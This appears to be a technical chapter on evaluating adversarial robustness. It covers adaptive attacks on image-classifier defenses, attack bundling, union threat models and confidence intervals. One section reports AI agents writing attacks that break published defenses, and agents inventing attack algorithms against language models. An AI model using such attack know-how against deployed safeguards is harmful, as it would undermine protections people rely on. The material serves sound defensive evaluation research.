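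Another defense blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's answers. Its designers had built an adaptive attack that averaged the finished adversarial examples from several standard attacks, but it did not account for the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many random blends at every PGD step. Accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%, close to the same model's 42.5% without blending. An attack can therefore circumvent a defense without reducing its accuracy to zero.

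A third defense has a separate detector for each class. The original attack was designed to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. An attack that aimed for one wrong class at a time, and had to fool only that class's detector, reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced and needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defense and adding complications only if that fails. They also warn against using a loss that can be high when the attack is not close to success, because then even a search that maximized the loss perfectly would fail. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

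Adversarial training is the main exception to this pattern of broken defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and that its robustness does not carry over to other threat models.

### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" dispute

Adaptive attacks can also have bugs, which can make a defense look less robust than it is. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defense that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers with a rule called CrossMax. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, models trained with the published code kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

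In November 2024, four researchers reported that an adaptive attack reduced the robust accuracy of multi-resolution self-ensembles to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded the allowed change of 8/255 from the original image. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could move 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 30.5/255 in the fourth, and could reach 160/255. The researchers acknowledged the mistake.

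Fort then ran attacks that stayed within the limit and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he called preliminary. His model was considerably stronger than the demonstration version the others had attacked.

The attackers corrected the bug, joined with a second team that had been testing the same defense, and published new figures in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The table shows accuracy on 100 images, averaged over ten runs because the defense is random. Each PGD attack adds something to the one in the row before.

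| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and an adaptive version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

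On CIFAR-10, the attack improved most when the evaluators computed it without CrossMax, which had masked the gradients. They then tested the resulting images on the full defense.

The two sides' final figures do not necessarily conflict, because the two sides attacked different models. Both CIFAR-100 figures are far below 48%, so AutoAttack had overestimated the defense's robustness. But neither is near zero, so Fort was right that the first evaluation had underestimated it. On CIFAR-10, the defense's remaining 11% accuracy is only about a quarter of what the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack.

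Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. He showed a lecture audience two altered images, a house that the model now classified as a road and a sea that it now classified as a mountain, and most people chose the same labels as the model. If this happens often, ε = 8/255 is too large a limit, because changes within the limit are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. But the evidence so far is two images, and the audience chose from a short list of classes. The other team found that some of their changes looked like the new class and others did not.

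The corrected evaluation recommends guarding against this kind of bug by having one program save the finished adversarial images and a separate program load them and test them on the original defense. The second program should also measure how far each adversarial image is from the image it was made from.

### Symptoms of a broken attack

Most errors in attacks make the defense look stronger than it is. Some of these errors produce results that a working attack should not give, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for such results before trusting any robustness figure.

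| Symptom | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the number of steps still raises the error rate | The attack has not converged | Add steps until the error rate levels off |
| A larger ε does not raise the error rate | The attack is probably flawed, since a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does | Plot the error rate against ε and fix the attack |
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is probably set up wrongly | Plot the loss at each step and try a smaller step size |
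| A black-box attack or random search beats a white-box attack | The defense is probably masking its gradients | Examine the images that only the weaker attack broke |
| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% error | The attack has a mistake, since the attacker could swap in an image of another class | Fix this before using any result |
| An attack on a randomized defense fails even with the randomness fixed | The attack does not work | Make it succeed first, then restore the randomness gradually |

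Two of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study showed such symptoms. In its original evaluation, one had nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. At that limit, an attacker can turn any image into a solid gray square, so no model can do better than guessing. The other defense detects attacks on speech recognition, and its designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change. This convinced Tramèr and colleagues that the attack contained an error. After correcting several details, they reached 100% success with small changes.

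An evaluator who sees these symptoms needs a better attack, but the defense may still be robust. The handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues was still 90.57% accurate against both versions of APGD and 88.56% accurate against Square Attack. The gradient attacks had therefore missed some adversarial examples, but the classifier was still fairly robust.

It is best to compare attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can cause a higher error rate overall and still miss images that random search breaks. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every check on their list.

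### Testing the attack on a planted adversarial example

A weak attack may show none of these symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test, similar to a unit test in software. The evaluator modifies the defense so that an adversarial example definitely exists near each image, then sees whether the attack finds one. For each image, the steps are:

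1. Pick random points well inside the permitted range and others exactly at distance ε from the image.
2. Run all of them through the defended network and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
3. Train a new final layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the points at distance ε in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the network with its new final layer.

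Every point at distance ε is now an adversarial example for the original image. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy, and passing it is little evidence that the attack works.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Nobody had broken two of the 13 before, and Zimmermann and colleagues used the test to find the problems in both. For one, the original attack scored only 4%. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change while it ran. After they fixed this and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 100%, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. For the other, the original attack had ignored the defense's detector. An attack on both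 the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but used the wrong labels. It moved images away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified model classifies every original image correctly. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

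An attack can also fail the test and still break a defense, as four of the improved attacks in the study did. A failure therefore mainly shows that a stronger attack may exist. The original evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" scored only 60%, which would have been a warning before anyone designed an adaptive attack.

### Monitoring the search and choosing the software

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose automatic checks on the attack's search. Before the attack, the evaluator checks a few images for two problems. If the gradient is zero or can't be computed, the evaluator uses a substitute gradient, as in BPDA. If the loss varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image, the evaluator averages over many such points.

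After the attack, the software looks for three more problems:

- The search found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later, unsuccessful image.
- The best loss was still improving in the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range.
- The image fools the substitute model that the attacker used but not the real defense, so the attack probably ignored part of the defense.

If none of these explains the failure, the evaluator runs an attack on a few images with no limit on the perturbation size. If that fails too, the search is probably stuck where the loss is flat, and the attack needs a different loss function. Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the indicators is triggered.

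PGD in the four most popular attack libraries at the time (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) mistakenly returned the last image instead of the best one. AutoAttack had a related flaw. It returned the original image when the attack failed, which can spoil a transfer test because the unsuccessful image might still have fooled another model.

The choice of software matters as well as the choice of attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, in over 800 configurations. They gave every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the model and kept the best image it found. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and they also found five programming errors in the attacks' code.

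They score each attack by how quickly it reduces accuracy as ε grows. Let A be the area under the attack's curve of accuracy against ε, and let A* be the area for an ideal attack that always uses the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks. Let ε₀ be the limit at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero. The score is

(clean accuracy × ε₀ − A) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 1 if it matches the ideal on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. Only a few attacks scored clearly higher than the rest, which helps an evaluator choose a gradient attack to start with.

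### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each has to suit a particular defense. AI agents that read a defense's code and write an attack for it have since weakened that conclusion. Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test such agents on 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a course. An agent must alter 1,000 images within the perturbation limit, and it succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them falls below half its clean accuracy.

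The agent attacks each defense in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, it got 31 of the 51 research defenses running, made 22 differentiable, completed an FGSM attack on 13, and extended it to an iterative attack on 11. Old software stopped many attempts, and none of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow. The agent also never found a way around gradient masking, although doing so is often the main task in an adaptive attack.

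In newer results from the published version of the benchmark, a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the simplified ones, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79% (Carlini and colleagues). Those models date from mid-2025 and current ones are much more capable, so an evaluator using an agent today could probably break more of the defenses. Even in 2025, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

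*Claudini* (2026) uses agents to invent new attack algorithms for language models. The new algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defense.

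## Combining the attacks into one error rate

Running several attacks produces a grid with one row per test input and one column per attack. A cell is 1 if that attack made the model err on that input and 0 otherwise. Papers summarize this grid in four common ways: the error rate under each attack, the average of those rates, the highest of those rates, and the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeded. The results can differ by tens of percentage points.

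### Four summaries of the same grid

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses a made-up model to show how listing each attack separately can mislead. The model's error rate is 1% with no attack and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. Because two of the three attacks barely work, the list can make the defense look fairly strong. But an attacker would use the third attack, so the defense has failed. Averaging the three gives about 38%, which is the error rate against an attacker who picks one of the three at random. Listing the attacks separately is still useful for diagnosing gradient masking.

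The other two summaries both take a maximum, but at different points in the calculation. Write e(i, a) for the cell in row i and column a, and n for the number of inputs. Then:

worst single-attack error = max over a of [ (1/n) Σᵢ e(i, a) ]

bundled error = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over a of e(i, a) ]

The worst single-attack error is the error rate against an attacker who tests every attack and then uses the best one on all inputs, while the bundled error is the rate against an attacker who picks the best attack for each input separately. Goodfellow named the per-input calculation "attack bundling", though the principle was already common in computer security.

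The bundled error is at least as high as the error rate of any single attack, including the strongest, because it counts every input that at least one attack breaks. It equals the strongest attack's error rate only if that attack breaks every input that any of the others breaks. As long as every recorded success is genuine, both rates are lower bounds on the robust error of the tested inputs, and the bundled error is at least as tight.

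Goodfellow's smallest example has two inputs and two attacks:

| Input | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The worst single-attack error is 50%, although the attacks together fool the model on both inputs. The gap can be much wider with more inputs and attacks. If there are n inputs and n attacks, and each attack breaks a different single input, the worst single-attack error is 1/n while the bundled error is 100%. With n = 1,000, a paper that reported only the worst single attack would give an error rate of 0.1% for a model that the attacks fool on every input.

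### How much difference it makes in practice

Real attacks overlap far more than this. Croce and Hein measured one of their larger differences on the network by Xiao and colleagues (2020), which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. The next table gives its error rates, with the separate attacks in the order APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack.

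| Summary | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Each attack separately | 60.01%, 67.66%, 20.72%, 79.56% |
| Average over attacks | 56.99% |
| Worst single attack | 79.56% |
| Bundled | 81.50% |
| As published | 47.6% |

Square Attack left 2,044 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, and the two versions of APGD caused the model to misclassify 194 of those. Combining the attacks therefore accounts for only about two percentage points of the gap between the published figure and the combined one, and most of the gap came from using stronger attacks.

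A defender could lower the average error by running more attacks that fail. FAB's error of 20.72% is the same as the model's clean error, so the attack caused no additional errors. Yet including it lowers the average from 69.08% over the other three attacks to 56.99%. Adding an attack can never lower the bundled error.

For most models, bundling changes little. Of the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main results, only five have a bundled accuracy more than one point below their accuracy under the strongest single attack. The largest difference is 2.17 points, and for 31 models the difference is 0.1 points or less. Carlini and colleagues also observe that the strongest single attack often gives a result very close to the bundled one, but they still recommend bundling. Nobody knows in advance which attack will be strongest, so the evaluator has to run them all anyway, and combining their results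 requires no further attacks.

Even a small drop in accuracy from bundling attacks can also change how defenses rank. Under the best single attack, a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang (2020) kept 35.41% accuracy and one by Jang and colleagues (2019) kept 34.96%. After bundling, the order reversed, with 34.22% for the first model and 34.95% for the second. These gaps may be sampling error, but papers often rank defenses on gaps this small. Carlini and colleagues add that bundling avoids inconclusive comparisons in which each defense does better against a different attack.

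### Building the bundle

Adding a column for the unaltered input keeps the bundled error from falling below the clean error, even if an attack leaks labels.

An evaluator with limited computing time can stop attacking an input as soon as one attack breaks it and use the time on the remaining inputs. Goodfellow recommends this for anyone who wants the highest error rate. The bundled error is the same as with the full grid, but the later columns cover only the inputs that survived the earlier attacks, so their success rates are not comparable with the others. The evaluator also can't check whether a gradient-free attack broke images that the gradient attacks missed. Running the full grid on a few hundred inputs is a reasonable compromise.

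Repeating one attack from several random starting points is also a form of bundling, with each start treated as a separate attack. Goodfellow tried both forms on a handwritten-digit classifier, using PGD with 40 steps and with 1,000. Bundling the two with random noise was slightly stronger than 1,000-step PGD alone, and adding restarts made the bundle stronger again.

For each input, the evaluator can also save the size of the smallest successful change that any attack found. Sorting the inputs by this size gives a curve of bundled error against ε, without a separate evaluation at each value of ε.

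Bundling is more vulnerable to a faulty attack than averaging is, because a single success is enough to mark an input as broken. If a bug lets one attack exceed the perturbation limit, as happened in the first evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", its false successes count toward the bundled error. Evaluators therefore have to recheck the saved examples before combining the attacks' results.

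### What an average hid in the NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain ran the 2017 contest mentioned earlier, which ranked defenses by average accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the final round had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organizers tested the defenses against the attacks on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style photographs, with perturbation limits between 4/255 and 16/255. The average covered only attacks that had processed every image. Afterward the organizers also computed each defense's accuracy under the single attack that lowered it most.

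| Entry | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The published raw scores imply that 145 attacks counted toward the ranking. The attack that reduced TSAIL's accuracy to 11.8% added only 0.6 percentage points to its average error because it was one of 145. Many of the other attacks were weak, and even the best targeted attack produced its intended wrong answer in only 40% of attempts. The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-case accuracy.

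An average also depends on who submits attacks. The baseline in the table, a model by Tramèr and colleagues, came first among 70 entries in an early round with an average of 95.3%. They then released it publicly, so competitors could compute attacks on it directly, and it averaged 77.3% in the final round. The two rounds used different images, but the stronger attacks probably explain most of the drop.

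The worst-case column lists each entry's lowest accuracy under any single attack, so even this column is not a bundled result. Moraes's entry classified at least 53.6% of the images correctly under each attack, but different attacks may have caused errors on different images. The share it classified correctly under all 145 attacks could be anywhere from zero to 53.6%, and the published scores aren't enough to narrow that range.

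### Attackers who get only one try

The bundled error may overstate the risk from real attackers who can't try every attack. An attacker might have only one chance to submit an image, or might see the image too late to run a long search. Such an attacker has to choose an attack for each input without knowing whether it will work. However the attacker chooses, the success rate can't exceed the bundled error, and the size of any gap between them depends on what the attacker knows.

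Having only one try barely hinders a white-box attacker who knows the input in advance, because the attacker can run every attack in the panel on a private copy of the model and submit only an example that works. Goodfellow makes the same point about services that ban accounts for suspicious experimentation, which doesn't stop anyone from experimenting on a copy.

An attacker who has no copy of the model but can query it can still test each candidate on it, if the service allows enough queries. An attacker with no access at all can test the candidates on several substitute models and submit the one that fools the most of them. This second attacker's success rate will usually be lower than the bundled error measured on the real model, and an evaluator can measure that rate by following the same procedure.

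The objection is strongest when the attacker doesn't know the input until the last moment. Even a white-box attacker may then have time for only one attack, so the highest error rate from any single attack is more realistic than the bundled error, provided that attack is fast enough. The bundled error would overstate such an attacker's success by two percentage points for the network by Xiao and colleagues, and by nearly 100 in Goodfellow's example with n attacks.

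The bundled error can also understate the risk, because an attacker may be free to choose the input. Suppose a filter has a bundled error of 5%, and an attacker with a copy of it needs to get any one of 50 images past it. If the images are independent, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The attacker can use the copy to find a vulnerable image beforehand and submit only that one.

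Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume an infinitely thorough attacker, whether they care about security, worst-case reliability or the gap between machine and human abilities. The bundled error is therefore the right main result to report in most evaluations. A defender who expects a more limited attacker can state the limits in the threat model and report that attacker's success rate alongside the bundled error.

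### Randomized defenses

If a defense makes random choices, the same altered image may fool it on one run and not on the next. Each cell of the grid is then a probability, p(i, a), that the image made by attack a fools the model on a fresh run. For an attacker who submits once, the bundled error becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ [ max over a of p(i, a) ]

Counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds once would exaggerate the error rate for an attacker who can submit only once. If four attacks each independently have a 10% chance of success on an input, at least one of them will succeed about 34% of the time, but a single submission will succeed only 10% of the time. Counting any success is correct only when the threat model allows one submission for each attack.

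For randomized defenses, Goodfellow suggests running the model several times on each candidate and keeping the candidate that does best on average. Croce and Hein did this with five runs per attack. They also left out FAB, because it returns images right at the boundary between two classes, where a slight random variation restores the correct answer. For three versions of defenses by Wang and colleagues (2019) and Yang and colleagues (2019), accuracy under the combined attacks was between 3.2 and 3.8 points lower than under the best single attack, a larger gap than for any of the 46 deterministic models.

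Some of that difference could be luck. In the example of four attacks with a 10% chance each, suppose the evaluator runs each attack's image five times and records the highest of the four success rates. That rate will average 24%, more than twice the true 10%, because picking the highest rate favors results inflated by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the attack for each input and a fresh set to measure its success.

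### Panels that span several threat models

So far, every attack in the panel has had the same threat model. Some defenses are claimed to withstand several kinds of change at once, usually limits on the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so an ℓ1 limit allows large changes to a few values, while an ℓ∞ limit allows small changes to all of them. For such a defense, the union error is the share of inputs for which a change allowed by any of the limits makes the model wrong, and union accuracy is one minus the union error. The calculation is the same as for bundling, with the attacks for all the limits in one grid.

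Recent accuracies are still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) trained image classifiers with several specialized subnetworks (experts) and a router that picks one for each input. *S2O* (2026) added a penalty on correlated weights to an existing training method for several distances. Both papers tested each distance with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracies, with the limits in the order ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞.

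| Model and dataset | Limits | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S2O*, CIFAR-10 | 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 59.9% | 65.3% | 73.6% | 59.9% |
| *S2O*, CIFAR-10 | 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 52.6% | 37.6% | 43.4% | 37.5% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-100 | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| Zhang and Wang, ImageNet-100 | 75, 2.0, 4/255 | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

In all four rows, the union accuracy is within 2.5 points of the lowest of the three separate accuracies. It therefore depends mostly on the distance with the lowest accuracy, and which distance that is depends largely on the chosen limits. Accuracy is lowest for ℓ1 in the first row and for ℓ2 in the second, which has larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits and a model trained for them.

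Sometimes one of the limits has no effect on the union. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. This is less than the first row's ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so the ℓ2 limit already permits every change that the ℓ∞ limit permits, and the union covers only two threat models. In the second row, changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit of 1.5, so the ℓ∞ limit permits some changes that the ℓ2 limit does not.

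Union accuracy also depends on the attacks used for each distance. Zhang and Wang designed an adaptive ℓ∞ attack against their own model, which steers the router toward the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert fail. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.58% under this attack, below the reported union accuracy of 18.23%. If the attack used the same perturbation limit and the figure is for the whole model, the true union accuracy is at most 14.58%. On ImageNet-100, relaxing a constraint on choosing experts raised accuracy under AutoAttack's ℓ∞ attacks from 41.96% to 47.53%, but lowered it under the adaptive attack from 38.18% to 15.67%. An evaluator who combined only the standard attacks would have preferred the more vulnerable version.

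Papers use the word "union" in different ways. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. Zhang and Wang's CIFAR-100 model would score 28.1% by that definition, although at most 19.71% of images survive both kinds of attack.

Evaluators should report the union if the defense is claimed to withstand all the listed changes, or if the attacker it is meant to stop can choose among them. They should also list each distance and its limit, because the union alone does not show which one caused the failures. Very broad unions may not distinguish between defenses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average had improved.

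If a defense claims robustness to only one kind of change, its headline figure should cover only that kind. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an ℓ∞ attack does not break a defense that claims to resist only ℓ2 changes. But the evaluator should still measure the ℓ2 size of the resulting examples, because any within the claimed ℓ2 limit count against the defense, whatever attack produced them. Comparing defenses with different claims is meaningful only if the evaluator tests them under the same threat model.

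If researchers claim that an image defense improves robustness in general, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing it with small rotations and shifts, common kinds of image corruption, and increasing amounts of random noise. The researchers should not have trained the model on these changes, since the purpose is to find out whether its robustness extends to new ones.

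## Computing a confidence interval for robust error

Bundling produces one column of zeros and ones, whose mean is the measured error rate M. A confidence interval shows how much M is likely to vary between random samples of inputs.

### The normal-approximation interval

Let p be the share of all the inputs the model is meant to handle that this panel of attacks would break. Nobody can attack them all, so evaluators use M as an estimate of p. The outcome on one randomly drawn input is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

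p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

When n is large, M approximately follows a normal distribution centered on p, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Since p is unknown, the usual formula puts M in its place:

95% interval = M ± 1.96 √( M(1 − M) / n )

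This is the normal-approximation interval, or Wald interval. In the earlier example, the model misclassified 370 of 1,000 images under attack. The standard error is √(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,000), or 1.53 percentage points, so the interval is 37% ± 3.0 points, or 34.0% to 40.0%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that if evaluators repeatedly drew new samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies in the one interval they have.

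The formula assumes the inputs are a random sample from the population of interest. An evaluator who attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has no sampling error for those images, so the interval estimates robust error on new images from the same source. It does not apply to other kinds of images, which a deployed model may well encounter.

The outcomes also have to be independent, which they are not if the sample contains several photographs of the same object or if the evaluator counts nine targeted attacks on one image as nine inputs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied this problem in face verification, where the same photograph can appear in many test pairs. In a simulation with 50 people and five photographs of each, an interval that ignored the overlap could make one of two equally accurate algorithms look worse.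 Language-model tests have a similar problem with groups of related prompts, which a later section covers.

The bundled error fits the formula well because it is a plain average of outcomes. The worst single-attack error is the highest of several averages, so chance inflates it slightly. The same bias arises when an evaluator tries many settings for an attack and reports only the best result. Choosing the attack on one set of images and measuring its error on another removes this bias.

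### How many inputs to attack

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, so planning for that value is safe. The table gives half-widths of the 95% interval in percentage points.

| Inputs attacked | Half-width at p = 0.5 | Half-width at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| 50,000 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Halving the width takes four times as many inputs. To find the sample size for a half-width h, solve the formula for n:

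n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / h²

At p = 0.5, a half-width of two points needs 2,401 inputs and one point needs 9,604.

Evaluators often test fewer images because strong attacks are slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to run AutoAttack against a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 62.82%. Good defenses take longest to test because AutoAttack skips its remaining attacks on an image once one succeeds. For ImageNet, they judged that using all 50,000 validation images would take too much computation, so they chose 5,000 at random for RobustBench. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, and they also cut the CIFAR-10 test set to 1,000 images for one especially slow randomized defense.

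Papers from 2026 still use samples of a few hundred images. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks deepfake detectors, uses 713 images from one dataset and 693 from another, which gives a half-width of about 3.7 points for each at p = 0.5. One of the datasets in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) has 204 images, which gives a half-width of 6.9 points.

The fairest simple way to choose a subset is to draw it at random from the whole test set before running any attack. Taking the first 1,000 files can give a very unrepresentative subset if the files are sorted by class. Drawing equal numbers from each class is fine if the test set's classes are the same size, and if anything makes the computed interval slightly too wide. Publishing the list of images, as Croce and colleagues do for ImageNet, lets others attack the same ones.

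Researchers can leave out images for reasons unrelated to the attack's result, but the error rate then applies only to images like those that remain. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* keeps only images with exactly one person and drops night scenes from a driving dataset, so its results apply to single people in good visibility. Dropping images after seeing the attack's results would bias the estimate, and a confidence interval would not correct for that. If a paper counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, n is the number of those images, for example 940 rather than the full 1,000.

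Evaluators should also fix n in advance. If they attack a few hundred images, check the interval, and continue only if the result is unclear, each extra check is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes a remedy called a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with 95% probability.

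In a simple version, the evaluator recomputes the interval only when n reaches a power of two. At n = 2^k, the interval may miss the true robust error with probability 0.05 / (k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 0.05 over all k. At n = 1,024, k is 10 and this probability is 0.05/110, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.5, and the half-width at p = 0.5 grows from 3.1 to 5.5 points. The wider interval may be worthwhile if most evaluations can stop early.

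### Where the normal approximation fails

Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 inputs and every attack fails. M is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 inputs can't prove that the panel would never succeed. The interval also has zero width when the panel breaks every input.

The interval from the normal approximation can also extend below 0% or above 100% when the measured rate is near either limit. Bowyer and colleagues show that this happens when the rate, or one minus it, is above zero but below 1 / (1 + n/1.96²), which is 3.7% for 100 inputs and 24% for 12. Talluri reports that an automatic screening test correctly identified gradient masking in 11 of the 12 configurations it flagged (92%). The normal approximation puts the upper end of the interval for that rate at 107%.

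These absurd results are easy to notice. It is harder to notice that ordinary-looking intervals may contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true rate, called its coverage, for many values of n and p. With n = 100, the coverage is 95.2% if p is 10.6% but only 91.1% if p is 10.7%. A larger sample does not reliably improve coverage. If p is 20%, the coverage is 94.6% at n = 30 and 92.8% at n = 98.

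In their most striking example, p = 0.5%, and coverage drops from 94.5% at n = 591 to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop comes from the case where the attack succeeds exactly once, which happens about 15% of the time. In that case, the upper end of the interval is 0.5006% at n = 591, which just includes the true rate, but 0.4997% at n = 592, which just excludes it.

Coverage averaged over many true rates is closer to 95% but still too low. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 inputs with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell well short of their nominal coverage in small samples. With 0 successes in 100, a bootstrap interval has zero width, because every resample consists of 100 zeros.

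Brown and colleagues show that two common textbook rules for using the normal approximation are unsafe. One requires the expected numbers of successes and failures to both be at least 5, and the other requires at least 10. Even for very large n, the coverage can drop to 87.0% under the first rule and to 90.5% under the second.

### Wilson and exact intervals

Much of the trouble comes from using M to compute the standard error. In 1927 E. B. Wilson published a method that avoids this. It tries every candidate value of p and keeps those for which M lies within 1.96 standard errors, computing the standard error from the candidate itself:

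|M − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

[ M + z²/(2n) ± z √( M(1 − M)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 successes in 100, the terms before and after the ± sign are both 0.0192, so the interval runs from 0% to 0.0384/1.0384, or 3.7%. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%. Its midpoint is the rate you would get by adding about two successes and two failures to the data, so it is a little closer to 50% than M is.

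The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal distribution. Its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of a count at or below the observed one is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of a count at or above the observed one is 2.5%. For 0 successes in 100, the upper end solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 3.6%.

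| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 11 of 12 | 76.0% to 107.3% | 64.6% to 98.5% | 61.5% to 99.8% |
| 370 of 1,000 | 34.0% to 40.0% | 34.1% to 40.0% | 34.0% to 40.1% |

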